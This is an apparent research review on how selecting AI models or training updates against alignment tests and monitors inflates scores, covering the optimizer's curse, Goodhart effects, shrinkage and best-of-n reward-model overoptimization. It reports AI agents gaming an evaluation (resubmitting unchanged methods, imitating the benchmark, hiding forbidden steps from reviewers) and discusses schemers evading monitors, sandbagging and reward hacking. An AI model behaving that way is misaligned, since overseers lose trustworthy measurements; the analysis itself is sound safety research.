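Such retesting happens in practice. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. According to the full paper, from Anthropic (2026), some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that variation in the scoring would raise its score. The researchers counted this as cheating, along with building training data to imitate the benchmark and hiding forbidden steps from the reviewer, and excluded the 2.4% of cases where they detected any of the three.

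A new candidate can also be so similar to the old one that testing it amounts to a retest, as when a developer changes only the random seed. nostalgebraist raises the worry that the released Claude 4 models might be the first candidates to pass a particular set of tests by luck, and might still tend to fail similar tests, as earlier candidates did. New tests of the same kind would show whether this had happened, as long as the developer had not used them to choose the model.

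### When the proposer learns from rejections

To get 50%, MacDermott also assumes that developers learn nothing from a failure. They usually do learn, and they often repair a rejected model instead of starting over.

If the developer repairs every rejected model among the same 1,000 candidates until it passes, all 1,000 eventually pass, and the 100 good ones are still good. If none of the repairs fixes the fault, the other 900 are still bad, so a passing model has a 10% chance of being good, the same as MacDermott's figure for training on the test. If one in ten repairs to bad models fixes the fault, the chance is 18%. It rises to about 50% if half do, and to about 75% if four in five do. With these numbers, repairing is better than starting afresh only if at least half of the repairs to bad models fix the fault rather than hide it.

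Developers who know only that a model failed can do little except try changes until it passes, and even pass-or-fail results gradually reveal information about the test. *Putting up Bumpers* therefore advises developers to look for the cause of a warning sign before they retrain, using training logs, training data and extra experiments.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) is much more pessimistic than MacDermott. It argues that when a whole field promotes models that score well on published benchmarks and designs the next ones to score better, the selection pressure is "functionally identical" to RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers). *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) similarly treats alignment tests as selection on a population, in which the next generation inherits data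 or design from the models that do well. A trait that helps a model pass the tests can then spread whether or not it reflects good values.

The comparison with RLHF has some mathematical support, since refitting a proposer to its accepted updates increases its pass rate. But the comparison only holds if something carries over from one candidate to the next. Nothing carries over in MacDermott's example, because each attempt begins with another idea from a fixed list. An accept-or-reject verdict also provides far less information than a gradient. Calling the process "functionally identical" to RLHF is therefore too strong for a developer who rejects a few models and starts again, and more apt for a field that spends years designing models around the same benchmarks.

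How much of this applies at a real company is an empirical question, and some evidence comes from Anthropic. Researchers who co-wrote its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4 told nostalgebraist, in a reply, that they had not iterated very hard against it. They said they had not deliberately ignored any evaluations until the end, but that when they had used a lot of information from one evaluation in training, they gave more weight to others. One of them noted that much of the assessment was adaptive red-teaming, in which testers keep looking for new ways to provoke bad behaviour, but conceded that repeating this until the testers found nothing would bring back the same problem somewhat later.

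In a later risk report on the same model, Anthropic (2025) says the early results mainly influenced broad choices, such as how much harmlessness training to use. The company also made a few dozen training prompts with the tool that ran its automated audits, but reports no appreciable change in the model's behaviour, even on the narrow subjects the prompts covered. It argues that the audits remained informative because the tool invents new scenarios during the audits and staff kept adding evaluations. This suggests a fairly weak selection effect for that model, but it is the developer's own account, and the effect could be stronger for a model that went through many more rounds.

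In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents worked in parallel on each problem, and each read a leaderboard of all earlier results before proposing its next method. The agents could not see the test questions, and the researchers never told them that a further, held-out benchmark existed. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. When agents optimised against only one benchmark instead of the usual three to five, the result did not generalise.

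So a proposer that studies its scores can still produce real improvements if it must satisfy several different tests at once. But the problems were well defined and the models were small. The held-out comparison shows only that some of the improvement was real, and Chen and colleagues warn that the winning score, the best of roughly 150, is biased upwards.

### The case for sometimes training on the monitor

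A longer reply to MacDermott accepts his arithmetic but disputes the conclusion that training on a test is always the worse choice. The odds that a passing model is good are the base odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Training on the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio but may also raise the base odds, so the odds that a passing model is good can rise or fall.

Suppose that training on MacDermott's test raised the share of good models from 10% to 40%, but also raised the share of bad models that passed from 10% to 50%. A passing model would then be 55% likely to be good, slightly better than before, and the developer would need about 1.5 attempts to get a pass instead of 5.6. If the share of good models rose only to 20%, a passing model would be 31% likely to be good, and the developer would have been better off leaving the test out of training. Needing fewer attempts matters because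 few developers could afford to discard several of their most expensive training runs.

The reply argues that the base rate might rise because a model may be too weak early in training to fake good behaviour. A penalty could then actually change its values, and those values might persist as it became more capable. The reply also argues that a developer with a good test and many retries should use the failures to learn which ideas are bad and stop drawing from them. The two sides did not reach agreement.

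*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* puts a number on the choice. Let R be the factor by which training on the monitor multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. If training also removes every weak schemer, the chance of a strong schemer becomes

P(strong) / (P(strong) + R · P(aligned))

This is no higher than it was before training if R is at least 1 + P(weak)/P(aligned). With 60% weak schemers and 30% aligned models, R must be at least 3, and according to the post, there is little evidence that training would generalise that well. The more often a monitor catches scheming across different training runs, the higher R must be, because there are more weak schemers that training could turn into strong ones.

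That condition compares training with leaving the model alone. If the developer would otherwise retry until something passed, R only has to exceed 1 for training to be safer, because retrying has an R of exactly 1. At R = 2, training would leave a 14% chance of a strong schemer, against 25% for retrying. MacDermott in effect expects R to be well below 1 for a test that is easy to evade. In his example, training changes the ratio of good models to undetectable bad ones from 100:90 to 100:900, an R of one tenth.

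Training on a monitor also leaves the developer with a worse instrument for judging the final model, an effect that none of these ratios includes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers) proposes training on some of the available tests and keeping the rest for evaluation. It is more favourable to training on monitors than MacDermott is, partly because ordinary alignment training already rewards answers that look good to a human or AI judge. It suggests that developers who train against a probe should keep that probe fixed and build a new one afterwards for evaluation, because retraining the probe every few steps would be more likely to produce a model that no probe can read. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise advises keeping acceptance tests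 independent of the score that the search optimises.

Dividing the tests this way would also let developers roughly estimate R, since they could train against some monitors and check the result with others. A commenter on the scheming-monitor post doubts that enough monitors with unrelated mistakes exist for this yet, and recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible. Another replies that this isn't always practical. When a model does many small harmful things, such as deliberately underperforming, this commenter argues that watching the same failures recur is of little use, and that training on the examples may make the model safer to use for research.

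## Theory: why the winning candidate scores too well

The upward bias that Chen and colleagues warned of affects any candidate a developer keeps because of its score. A short calculation gives the size of this bias and how much of a winner's apparent lead is real.

### The best of n candidates

Suppose the candidates' true quality is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation s. The monitor's score for each candidate is its true quality plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation e. The errors are independent of quality and of each other.

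score = true quality + error

The scores then have mean μ and standard deviation w = √(s² + e²). The reliability r = s²/w² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences.

The highest of n independent normal draws is, on average, κ(n) standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's average score is μ + κ(n)w. There is no simple formula for κ(n), but it is easy to compute numerically. It is 0.85 for three draws and 1.54 for ten.

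For normal variables, candidates with a score of m have an average true quality of μ + r(m − μ). The developer picks the winner using only the scores, so the formula applies to the winner too. On average, the winner's true quality is μ + rκ(n)w, and its score is too high by (1 − r)κ(n)w.

The table sets μ to 0 and e to 1, and compares a pool of candidates that differ a good deal (s = 1) with a pool of nearly identical ones (s = 0.2).

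| Candidates | κ(n) | Winner's score, s = 1 | Its true quality | Winner's score, s = 0.2 | Its true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.57 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.56 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.31 | 0.13 |

On average, half of the winner's lead is real when s = 1, but only 4% is real when s = 0.2. In the second case, the best of 100 candidates scores 2.56 on average but is only 0.10 better than the average candidate, and about three in ten such winners are worse than the average candidate.

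Trying more candidates increases the error in the winner's score but doesn't change the proportion of the score that is real. Both the score and its error grow slowly, roughly doubling when there are a hundred times as many candidates.

Researchers have rediscovered the effect several times. Harrison and March (1984) described "postdecision surprise", the gap between the value a decision-maker expected and the value they got. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who take estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased.

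Their proof is very short and needs neither normal distributions nor independent errors. As Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, it compares the winner with the candidate that is truly best:

score(winner) − quality(winner) ≥ score(winner) − quality(best) ≥ score(best) − quality(best)

The first inequality holds because no candidate has higher quality than the best one, and the second because none has a higher score than the winner. If the scores are unbiased, the last expression is zero on average, so the first expression cannot be negative on average.

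The curse is worst when the candidates are equally good, because then the choice depends only on error. With three equal candidates, the winner's score is too high by 0.85e. If their true qualities are instead −e, 0 and +e, the developer picks the best one 73% of the time and the score is too high by 0.54e. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.22 for this case, but in their 2007 correction they traced the mistake to an error in the simulation.

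It is still reasonable to pick the top scorer. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the decisions need not be bad, and that the problem is the over-optimistic estimate of what they will achieve. In the s = 0.2 example, the truly best of 100 candidates is 0.50 above average. Choosing by score achieves a fifth of that, and no other use of the same scores would do better. The developer's mistake would be to take the winning score of 2.56 at face value, for instance by treating it as proof that the update is safe enough to release.

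### Accepting one candidate at a time

This bias also affects developers who never compare candidates with each other. Marks (2013) points out in *The Satisficer's Curse* that the bias arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a threshold.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give an example with a single candidate whose true effect is −e, so it makes the model worse by one standard deviation of the noise. The gate accepts it if the measured gain is above zero, which requires an error greater than e. This happens 16% of the time. The average error in those cases is

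e · φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ 1.53e

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. When the gate accepts this candidate, it therefore seems to improve the model by about 0.53e on average, although it makes the model worse by e.

The same formula works for other true effects:

| True effect | Chance of acceptance | Average error if accepted | Average measured gain if accepted |
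|---|---|---|---|
| +e | 84% | 0.29e | 1.29e |
| 0 | 50% | 0.80e | 0.80e |
| −e | 16% | 1.53e | 0.53e |
| −2e | 2% | 2.37e | 0.37e |

Among candidates that pass the gate, the worse the candidate, the more its score overstates its quality. The measured gain is positive in every row because the gate rejects all other updates, so a log of accepted updates will show steady progress even if the model has not improved.

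Hu and Tang prove a version of this for a chain of updates. If every proposal is equally harmful and each round uses new test questions, the model gets worse at a steady average rate, even though every accepted update scores as an improvement. In the example above, 100 rounds would produce about 16 accepted updates. The model would lose about 16e in quality, while the measured gains would add up to about 8e.

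When the gate reuses the same questions, an incumbent that was lucky on them keeps its inflated score and is harder to beat. Hu and Tang suggest that this may make the gate more cautious, possibly causing it to reject real improvements. They measured the inflation in agents that rewrite their own instructions.

### A fixed threshold compared with keeping the best

A gate that passes 1% of candidates must test 100 on average to find one that passes. Candidates that pass score on average 2.67w above the mean, where w is the standard deviation of the scores, compared with 2.51w for the best of 100, so the two methods apply about the same selection pressure. In the normal model, the same share of this score advantage reflects real quality under both methods.

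With best-of-n, each extra candidate the developer tries raises the winner's expected error, but with a fixed threshold, as in MacDermott's example, earlier failures don't change it.

But that error does depend on the pool. Suppose s and e are both 1 and the threshold is 3. If the pool averages 0, then 1.7% of candidates pass, with an average score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.75. If the pool averages −2, about one candidate in 5,000 passes. The passing candidates' average score is nearly the same, 3.4, but their average true quality is 0.68.

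### An upper limit on the bias

Real development rarely follows either of these simple procedures. Developers look at some scores, drop a line of work, return to it and pick something in the end. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit that covers any such process. If each score's error is normal with standard deviation σ, or has tails no heavier than that, then

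|average error of the chosen candidate's score| ≤ σ√(2I)

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the scores. It measures how strongly the choice depends on the random errors in the scores. A choice made without looking at the scores, or made on separate data, has an I of zero and no bias, so a held-out score is trustworthy in this respect.

If a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n equally good candidates, each is equally likely to win and I is ln n. For 100 candidates, the limit is 3.03σ and the exact value is 2.51σ. For 1,000, they are 3.72σ and 3.24σ, and they converge as n grows. Choosing at random among the top ten of 100 reduces I to ln 10 and the limit to 2.15σ, but lowers the expected quality of the chosen candidate whenever the candidates differ in quality.

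The limit also depends on how much the monitor reveals. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats of information. If a proposer sees only 20 verdicts on the same set of questions, I is at most 13.9 nats and the bias is at most 5.3σ, whatever strategy the proposer uses. Exact scores can carry far more information per test. Using four times as many questions halves the limit, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of questions.

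In Russo and Zou's framework, though, error includes only what would change if someone collected the data again, so it excludes blind spots shared by every test of the same kind. Suppose s and e are both 1, and the error variance comes half from luck in the choice of questions and half from blind spots that affect some candidates more than others. The best of 100 candidates then scores 3.55 on average. A held-out test with new questions of the same kind removes the luck but not the blind spots, so the candidate's average score falls to about 2.66, which is still above its average true quality of 1.77.

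### When a few errors are enormous

In the normal model, harder selection always brings some further improvement. Whether this is true in general depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A normal distribution has light tails, so an error of six standard deviations is almost a million times rarer than one of three. With a heavy-tailed distribution such as a power law, doubling an error divides its probability only by a roughly constant factor.

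*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about accepting only candidates that score above a threshold. Both assume that the error in the score is independent of true quality. If the error has sufficiently light tails and quality has no upper bound, the average quality of the accepted candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a much lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted candidates eventually falls back to that of the unselected pool.

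An extreme score most likely comes from a good candidate with a fairly large error if the errors are light-tailed. If they are heavy-tailed, it most likely comes from a single huge error, which is as likely to happen to a mediocre candidate as to a good one.

A small change to the earlier example shows this. Let s and e be 1 as before, but suppose that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a fault in the monitor that adds a huge amount to its score, and that these amounts vary so widely that the candidate with the largest one always wins. The winner's average true quality is 1.08 with ten candidates and 1.60 with 100. With 1,000 candidates, the pool contains at least one fault 63% of the time, and the average drops to 0.84. With 10,000, the average is practically zero, which is no better than picking a candidate at random.

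A moderate fixed threshold works much better with this monitor, because a candidate gains nothing by scoring far above it. If the developer accepts the first candidate that scores above 3, about one accepted candidate in 18 is a fault, and the average true quality is 1.66. But with a threshold of 6, 99% of accepted candidates are faults and the average true quality is 0.03, because ordinary candidates almost never score that high.

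El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how quality changes as selection gets stricter, for several combinations of error and quality distributions. With normal errors and normal quality, quality keeps rising, although the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates fades very slowly. If quality lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, quality rises and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law instead, quality rises, then drops sharply back to the unselected average. Over part of that range, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top candidates.

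For heavy-tailed errors, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation between score and quality. Even with a correlation of 0.99, this would mean keeping at least the top 14%. That would be alarming if it held generally, since few monitors come close to 0.99, but another of their examples shows how much the limit depends on the distributions involved. In that example, quality also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the errors, and harm begins only when selection reaches about one candidate in four million. Under the suggested rule, selection would have stopped at one in 256.

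Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are for the rewards from two reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's answers. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. Experiments with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, have found that strong selection on a reward model can still make answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality.

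### When the error depends on quality

If worse candidates tend to receive more flattering errors, the normal model can go wrong too. Let a be the variance of true quality, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them, with all means at zero. Candidates with a score of m then have an average true quality of

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that quality keeps rising with the threshold in this setting as long as quality varies more than the error. If the error varies more, quality can fall. For example, when a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. A monitor could behave like this if the candidates with the worst faults were also the best at concealing them.

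A monitor's errors can do damage even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality has a standard deviation of 1. The monitor measures candidates perfectly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all very high scores come from these mediocre candidates, and raising the threshold can never push the average quality of accepted candidates above 1.

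El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a much worse case, in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality but have heavier tails for worse candidates. As selection becomes stricter, the average true quality of the survivors falls without limit. Lighter tails can also be more harmful than heavier ones. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where low quality goes with large errors, quality falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail.

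These constructions are artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation that is closer to a real choice. They drew 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure of user satisfaction that underestimated how much the recommendations would change the user's tastes. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, which most developers would consider good. The winning version scored 61,099 on the measure but 986 on the true goal, where another version would have scored 56,539.

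*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes from results like these that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit optimisation. The mathematics partly supports the first claim. That point depends on rare errors, and an audit of 100 candidates has a 90% chance of missing a fault that affects one in 1,000. But the theorems describe what happens as selection becomes ever stricter, and a developer who tries 20 candidates may be nowhere near that point. The argument is strongest for automated proposers that can generate thousands of candidates.

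### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to treat scores as noisy evidence and combine them with a prior, an estimate of how good candidates usually are. In the normal model, this shrinks a score m towards the average μ by replacing it with μ + r(m − μ). The best score among 100 candidates then falls from 3.55 to 1.77 when s is 1, and from 2.56 to 0.10 when s is 0.2. If the prior is right, the winner's adjusted score is correct on average, however many candidates there were.

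Shrinkage changes the winner's estimated value, but it can change which candidate wins only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose candidates average 60, and one scores 80 on a short test with a reliability of 0.3, while another scores 76 on a long test with a reliability of 0.8. The adjusted scores are 66 and 72.8, so the second candidate is the better choice. Choosing by raw scores would favour the candidates with the noisiest tests.

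Shrinkage also gives a threshold for a gate that compares a candidate with the incumbent. Hu and Tang show that, if errors are independent, the gate gets the best expected result for a single decision by accepting a candidate only when its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s², where μ is now the average true effect of a proposal. If proposals lose 2 points on average, with s = 2 and e = 3, the measured gain should be more than 4.5 points. Accepting any apparent gain is the best rule only if proposals neither help nor harm on average.

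The weak point of shrinkage is that it needs a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. One answer is to estimate the prior's variance from the scores, by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of all the candidates' scores. This works poorly when shrinkage matters most. In the s = 0.2 example, the scores have a variance of 1.04, of which 1.00 is noise. With 100 candidates, the measured variance will typically be off by about 0.15, which is much larger than the 0.04 the developer is trying to estimate. An estimate that much too high would put the reliability at 16% instead of 4%, and make the winner's adjusted score four times as high as it should be.

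Developers usually estimate the noise by repeating the test. This method treats differences between candidates that come from a blind spot as differences in true quality, so the adjusted score is still too high.

Some methods don't need a full prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) derives estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to A/B tests, the randomised comparisons that companies use to decide which product changes to launch.

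### Errors that all the candidates share

Suppose a monitor overrates every candidate by 5 points because it never tests for some common fault. The average score and the winner's score both rise by 5, so shrinking the winner's score towards the average does not remove the error. Nobody could detect the error from the scores alone, because candidates that were truly 5 points better would have received the same scores.

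Shared errors reduce the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler give the example of a company comparing ways to develop an oil field, where every option relies on the same estimate of how much oil there is. In a simplified version with two equally good options, each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they are identical, it is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the errors average to zero. But the company has only one field, and its estimate for that field can still be wrong by the full amount.

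An error that shifts every candidate's score equally doesn't affect which candidate wins, but it can affect whether the gate accepts anything. If the monitor scores every candidate five points too high, a whole pool of bad candidates may pass a fixed threshold. Comparing candidates with the incumbent cancels the error if the monitor overrates the incumbent just as much. Otherwise, every comparison is off by the same amount. For example, if the incumbent happened to do badly on the current questions and scored 3 points too low, every candidate's improvement over it would look 3 points larger than it is.

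Hu and Tang's version of shrinkage can correct a shared error if the developer has separate evidence about the average proposal. Suppose proposals normally lose 2 points and differ from each other by only a couple of points, but a batch of 20 shows an average gain of 1. That 3-point gap is very unlikely to come from luck in the individual candidates, so most of it must be an error they share, which the developer can subtract. The evidence about normal proposals has to come from a different kind of measurement, because earlier readings from the same monitor would contain the same error.

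## Best-of-n experiments with reward models and how far the comparison holds

The formulas so far describe the effect of selection when monitor error follows a given distribution. To learn how real errors behave, researchers have to pick the few highest-scoring candidates out of many, using an imperfect score, and then check how good those candidates really are. They have mostly done this with language models' answers, which are easy to generate by the thousand.

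### The gold reward model experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they had a language model write n answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy score and checked its gold score.

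One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the highest proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, and a clear pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

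To measure how hard each n selects, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence between the winning answers and ordinary ones. Let u be the share of possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u is −1/n. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹), so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

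For large n, this is about one nat less than the ln(1/pass rate) of a gate that passes one candidate in n.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, and is accurate only when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice. If a model has just two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62 for n = 100. A proposer that keeps suggesting the same few edits is therefore under less selection pressure than the number of attempts implies.

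Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score over a single random answer closely followed

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the value of d at the peak, although one caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The last column of the table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the curve's shape.

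| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain if α = 1 and β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these coefficients, the gain peaks at about 147 candidates. Ten candidates give 83% of the maximum gain, and the winner would not become as poor as a random answer until about 24 million. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to n = 60,000.

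Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. When a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the answers, selection improved the gold score less than it did for a model with 1.2 billion, because the larger model's answers were better to begin with. However, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This suggests that the point where selection begins to do harm depends more on the monitor than on the proposer.

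### What a falling score implies

When errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, true quality keeps rising with the score, so regression to the mean can't explain the decline. A decline requires errors with heavier tails, errors that depend on quality, or a score that stops tracking quality for unusual candidates. Gao and colleagues think the last is mainly responsible. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

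Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, offer an explanation that suits gating, because it divides candidates into good and bad. Suppose good candidates' scores are normal with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and bad candidates' scores are normal with a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. With few candidates, the higher mean usually decides the contest and a good one wins. With many, the wider spread decides it, and eventually a bad candidate nearly always wins. The best bad score catches up with the best good score at roughly

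n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²)]

If the means are 1 apart and σ₁ is 1, then n* is about 3,000 when σ₂ is 1.25 but about 7 when σ₂ is 1.5. The formula is crude at small n, where the real crossover comes later, but it shows that the crossover depends heavily on how widely a monitor's scores vary among bad candidates, which few developers measure. With other combinations of mean and spread, accuracy can also rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall before it rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the same four patterns.

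Best-of-n can still work very well if n is well chosen. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that it can be optimal with an ideal n, under strict conditions on how often the starting model produces good answers, but that a large n leads to reward hacking (high scores without real quality). In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measured success by how often the chosen answer beats one from the starting model. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-tuned n is optimal under much milder conditions, and a variant that penalises unlikely answers does not get worse as n grows. But tuning n requires some measure of true quality, and developers use misalignment monitors because they lack a direct one.

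### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

Gao and colleagues also trained models against the same proxies with reinforcement learning. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it followed a different formula, R = d(α − β ln d), and both the rise and the fall required far more KL divergence than with best-of-n. On a chart of gold score against KL divergence, reinforcement learning therefore appears to optimise against the proxy more slowly.

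Comparing the two methods at equal divergence is misleading. Best-of-n picks from what the model already produces, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence affects neither score, while a very small change in the right direction can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

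The same pattern can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. With loose limits on divergence, models were often at their best after a quarter of the training data.

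Converting a gate's pass rate into nats and reading the result off a best-of-n curve would overstate how hard the gate selects on the score. A gate that passes 1% of candidates selects on the score about as hard as keeping the best of 100, but its KL divergence of 4.61 nats equals that of keeping the best of about 270.

### How much selection the labels can support

A monitor trained on few examples should fail sooner under selection. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence.

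The theory assumes that true quality is normal with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. The gain over a selector that ignores quality is then at most

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof treats the two limits separately. For K, by a standard inequality, moving K nats away from the quality-blind selector gains at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This expression is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The result has the same form as Russo and Zou's limit on the error in a winning score, but here it limits the real improvement.

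A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and the data give no reason to think that an answer that was never compared is better than average. The selector can therefore do no better than choose the best of the compared answers that are relevant to the prompt. On average, there are at most 2pM of these, and the best of m normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

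Aouad and colleagues also show that a selector can get fairly close to the limit. If it compares every pair among √(2M) answers, it gets a full ranking and can pick the highest-ranked relevant answer. The guaranteed gain has the same form as the limit, up to a constant, but with p√(2M) in place of 2pM.

Their experiment used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired these answers to make 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 comparisons and the full set. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers on each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached at any n.

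For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, and fitted slightly better than √log M when the labels were noisy. √log M fitted best in the other eight of the ten settings. The experiment is clear evidence that extra labels bring steeply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence that √log M is the right form. The highest gold scores are also somewhat idealised, because finding the best n required the gold model.

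Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). Since K is about ln n − 1, the number of candidates worth trying would grow roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Suppose a developer builds a monitor from 50 pairs of models, knowing which model in each pair is better, and all 50 pairs are relevant to the new candidates. The upper limit stops rising when K reaches 4.6 nats, or about 270 candidates, but the guaranteed gain stops rising at 2.3 nats, or about 26. Because n grows exponentially with K, this gap of 2.3 nats is a tenfold difference in the number of candidates. The result is therefore more useful as a warning against trying thousands of candidates with a monitor built from dozens of examples than as a precise budget.

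The theory predicts that extra candidates beyond this point neither help nor harm. Its ideal proxy is a correctly shrunk estimate, which equals true quality on average no matter how strongly it is selected on. Real reward models lack this property, so the gold scores of the outputs they select can fall.

### From answers to updates

The parts of these experiments correspond to the parts of a gate as follows.

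| Best-of-n experiment | Gating a training update |
|---|---|
| Answer | Candidate update |
| Model that writes the answers | Proposer |
| Proxy reward model | Monitor |
| Gold reward model | True quality |
| Number of answers, n | Number of candidates tried |
| Labelled comparisons | Examples used to build the monitor |

The mathematics of choosing the best of n is the same for reward-model experiments and for accepting or rejecting training updates. The two may differ in the number of candidates, the stopping rule, the starting point of each round and the kind of error the monitor makes.

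Training runs are expensive, so a developer may have only a few candidates to choose from. Keeping the best of five applies only 0.81 nats of selection. In the invented example above, that is well short of the peak, and more candidates would still help. But some kinds of update take little compute. Gan and Isola scored as many as 5,000 random changes to a model's weights in a single search, and keeping the best of 5,000 would apply 7.5 nats.

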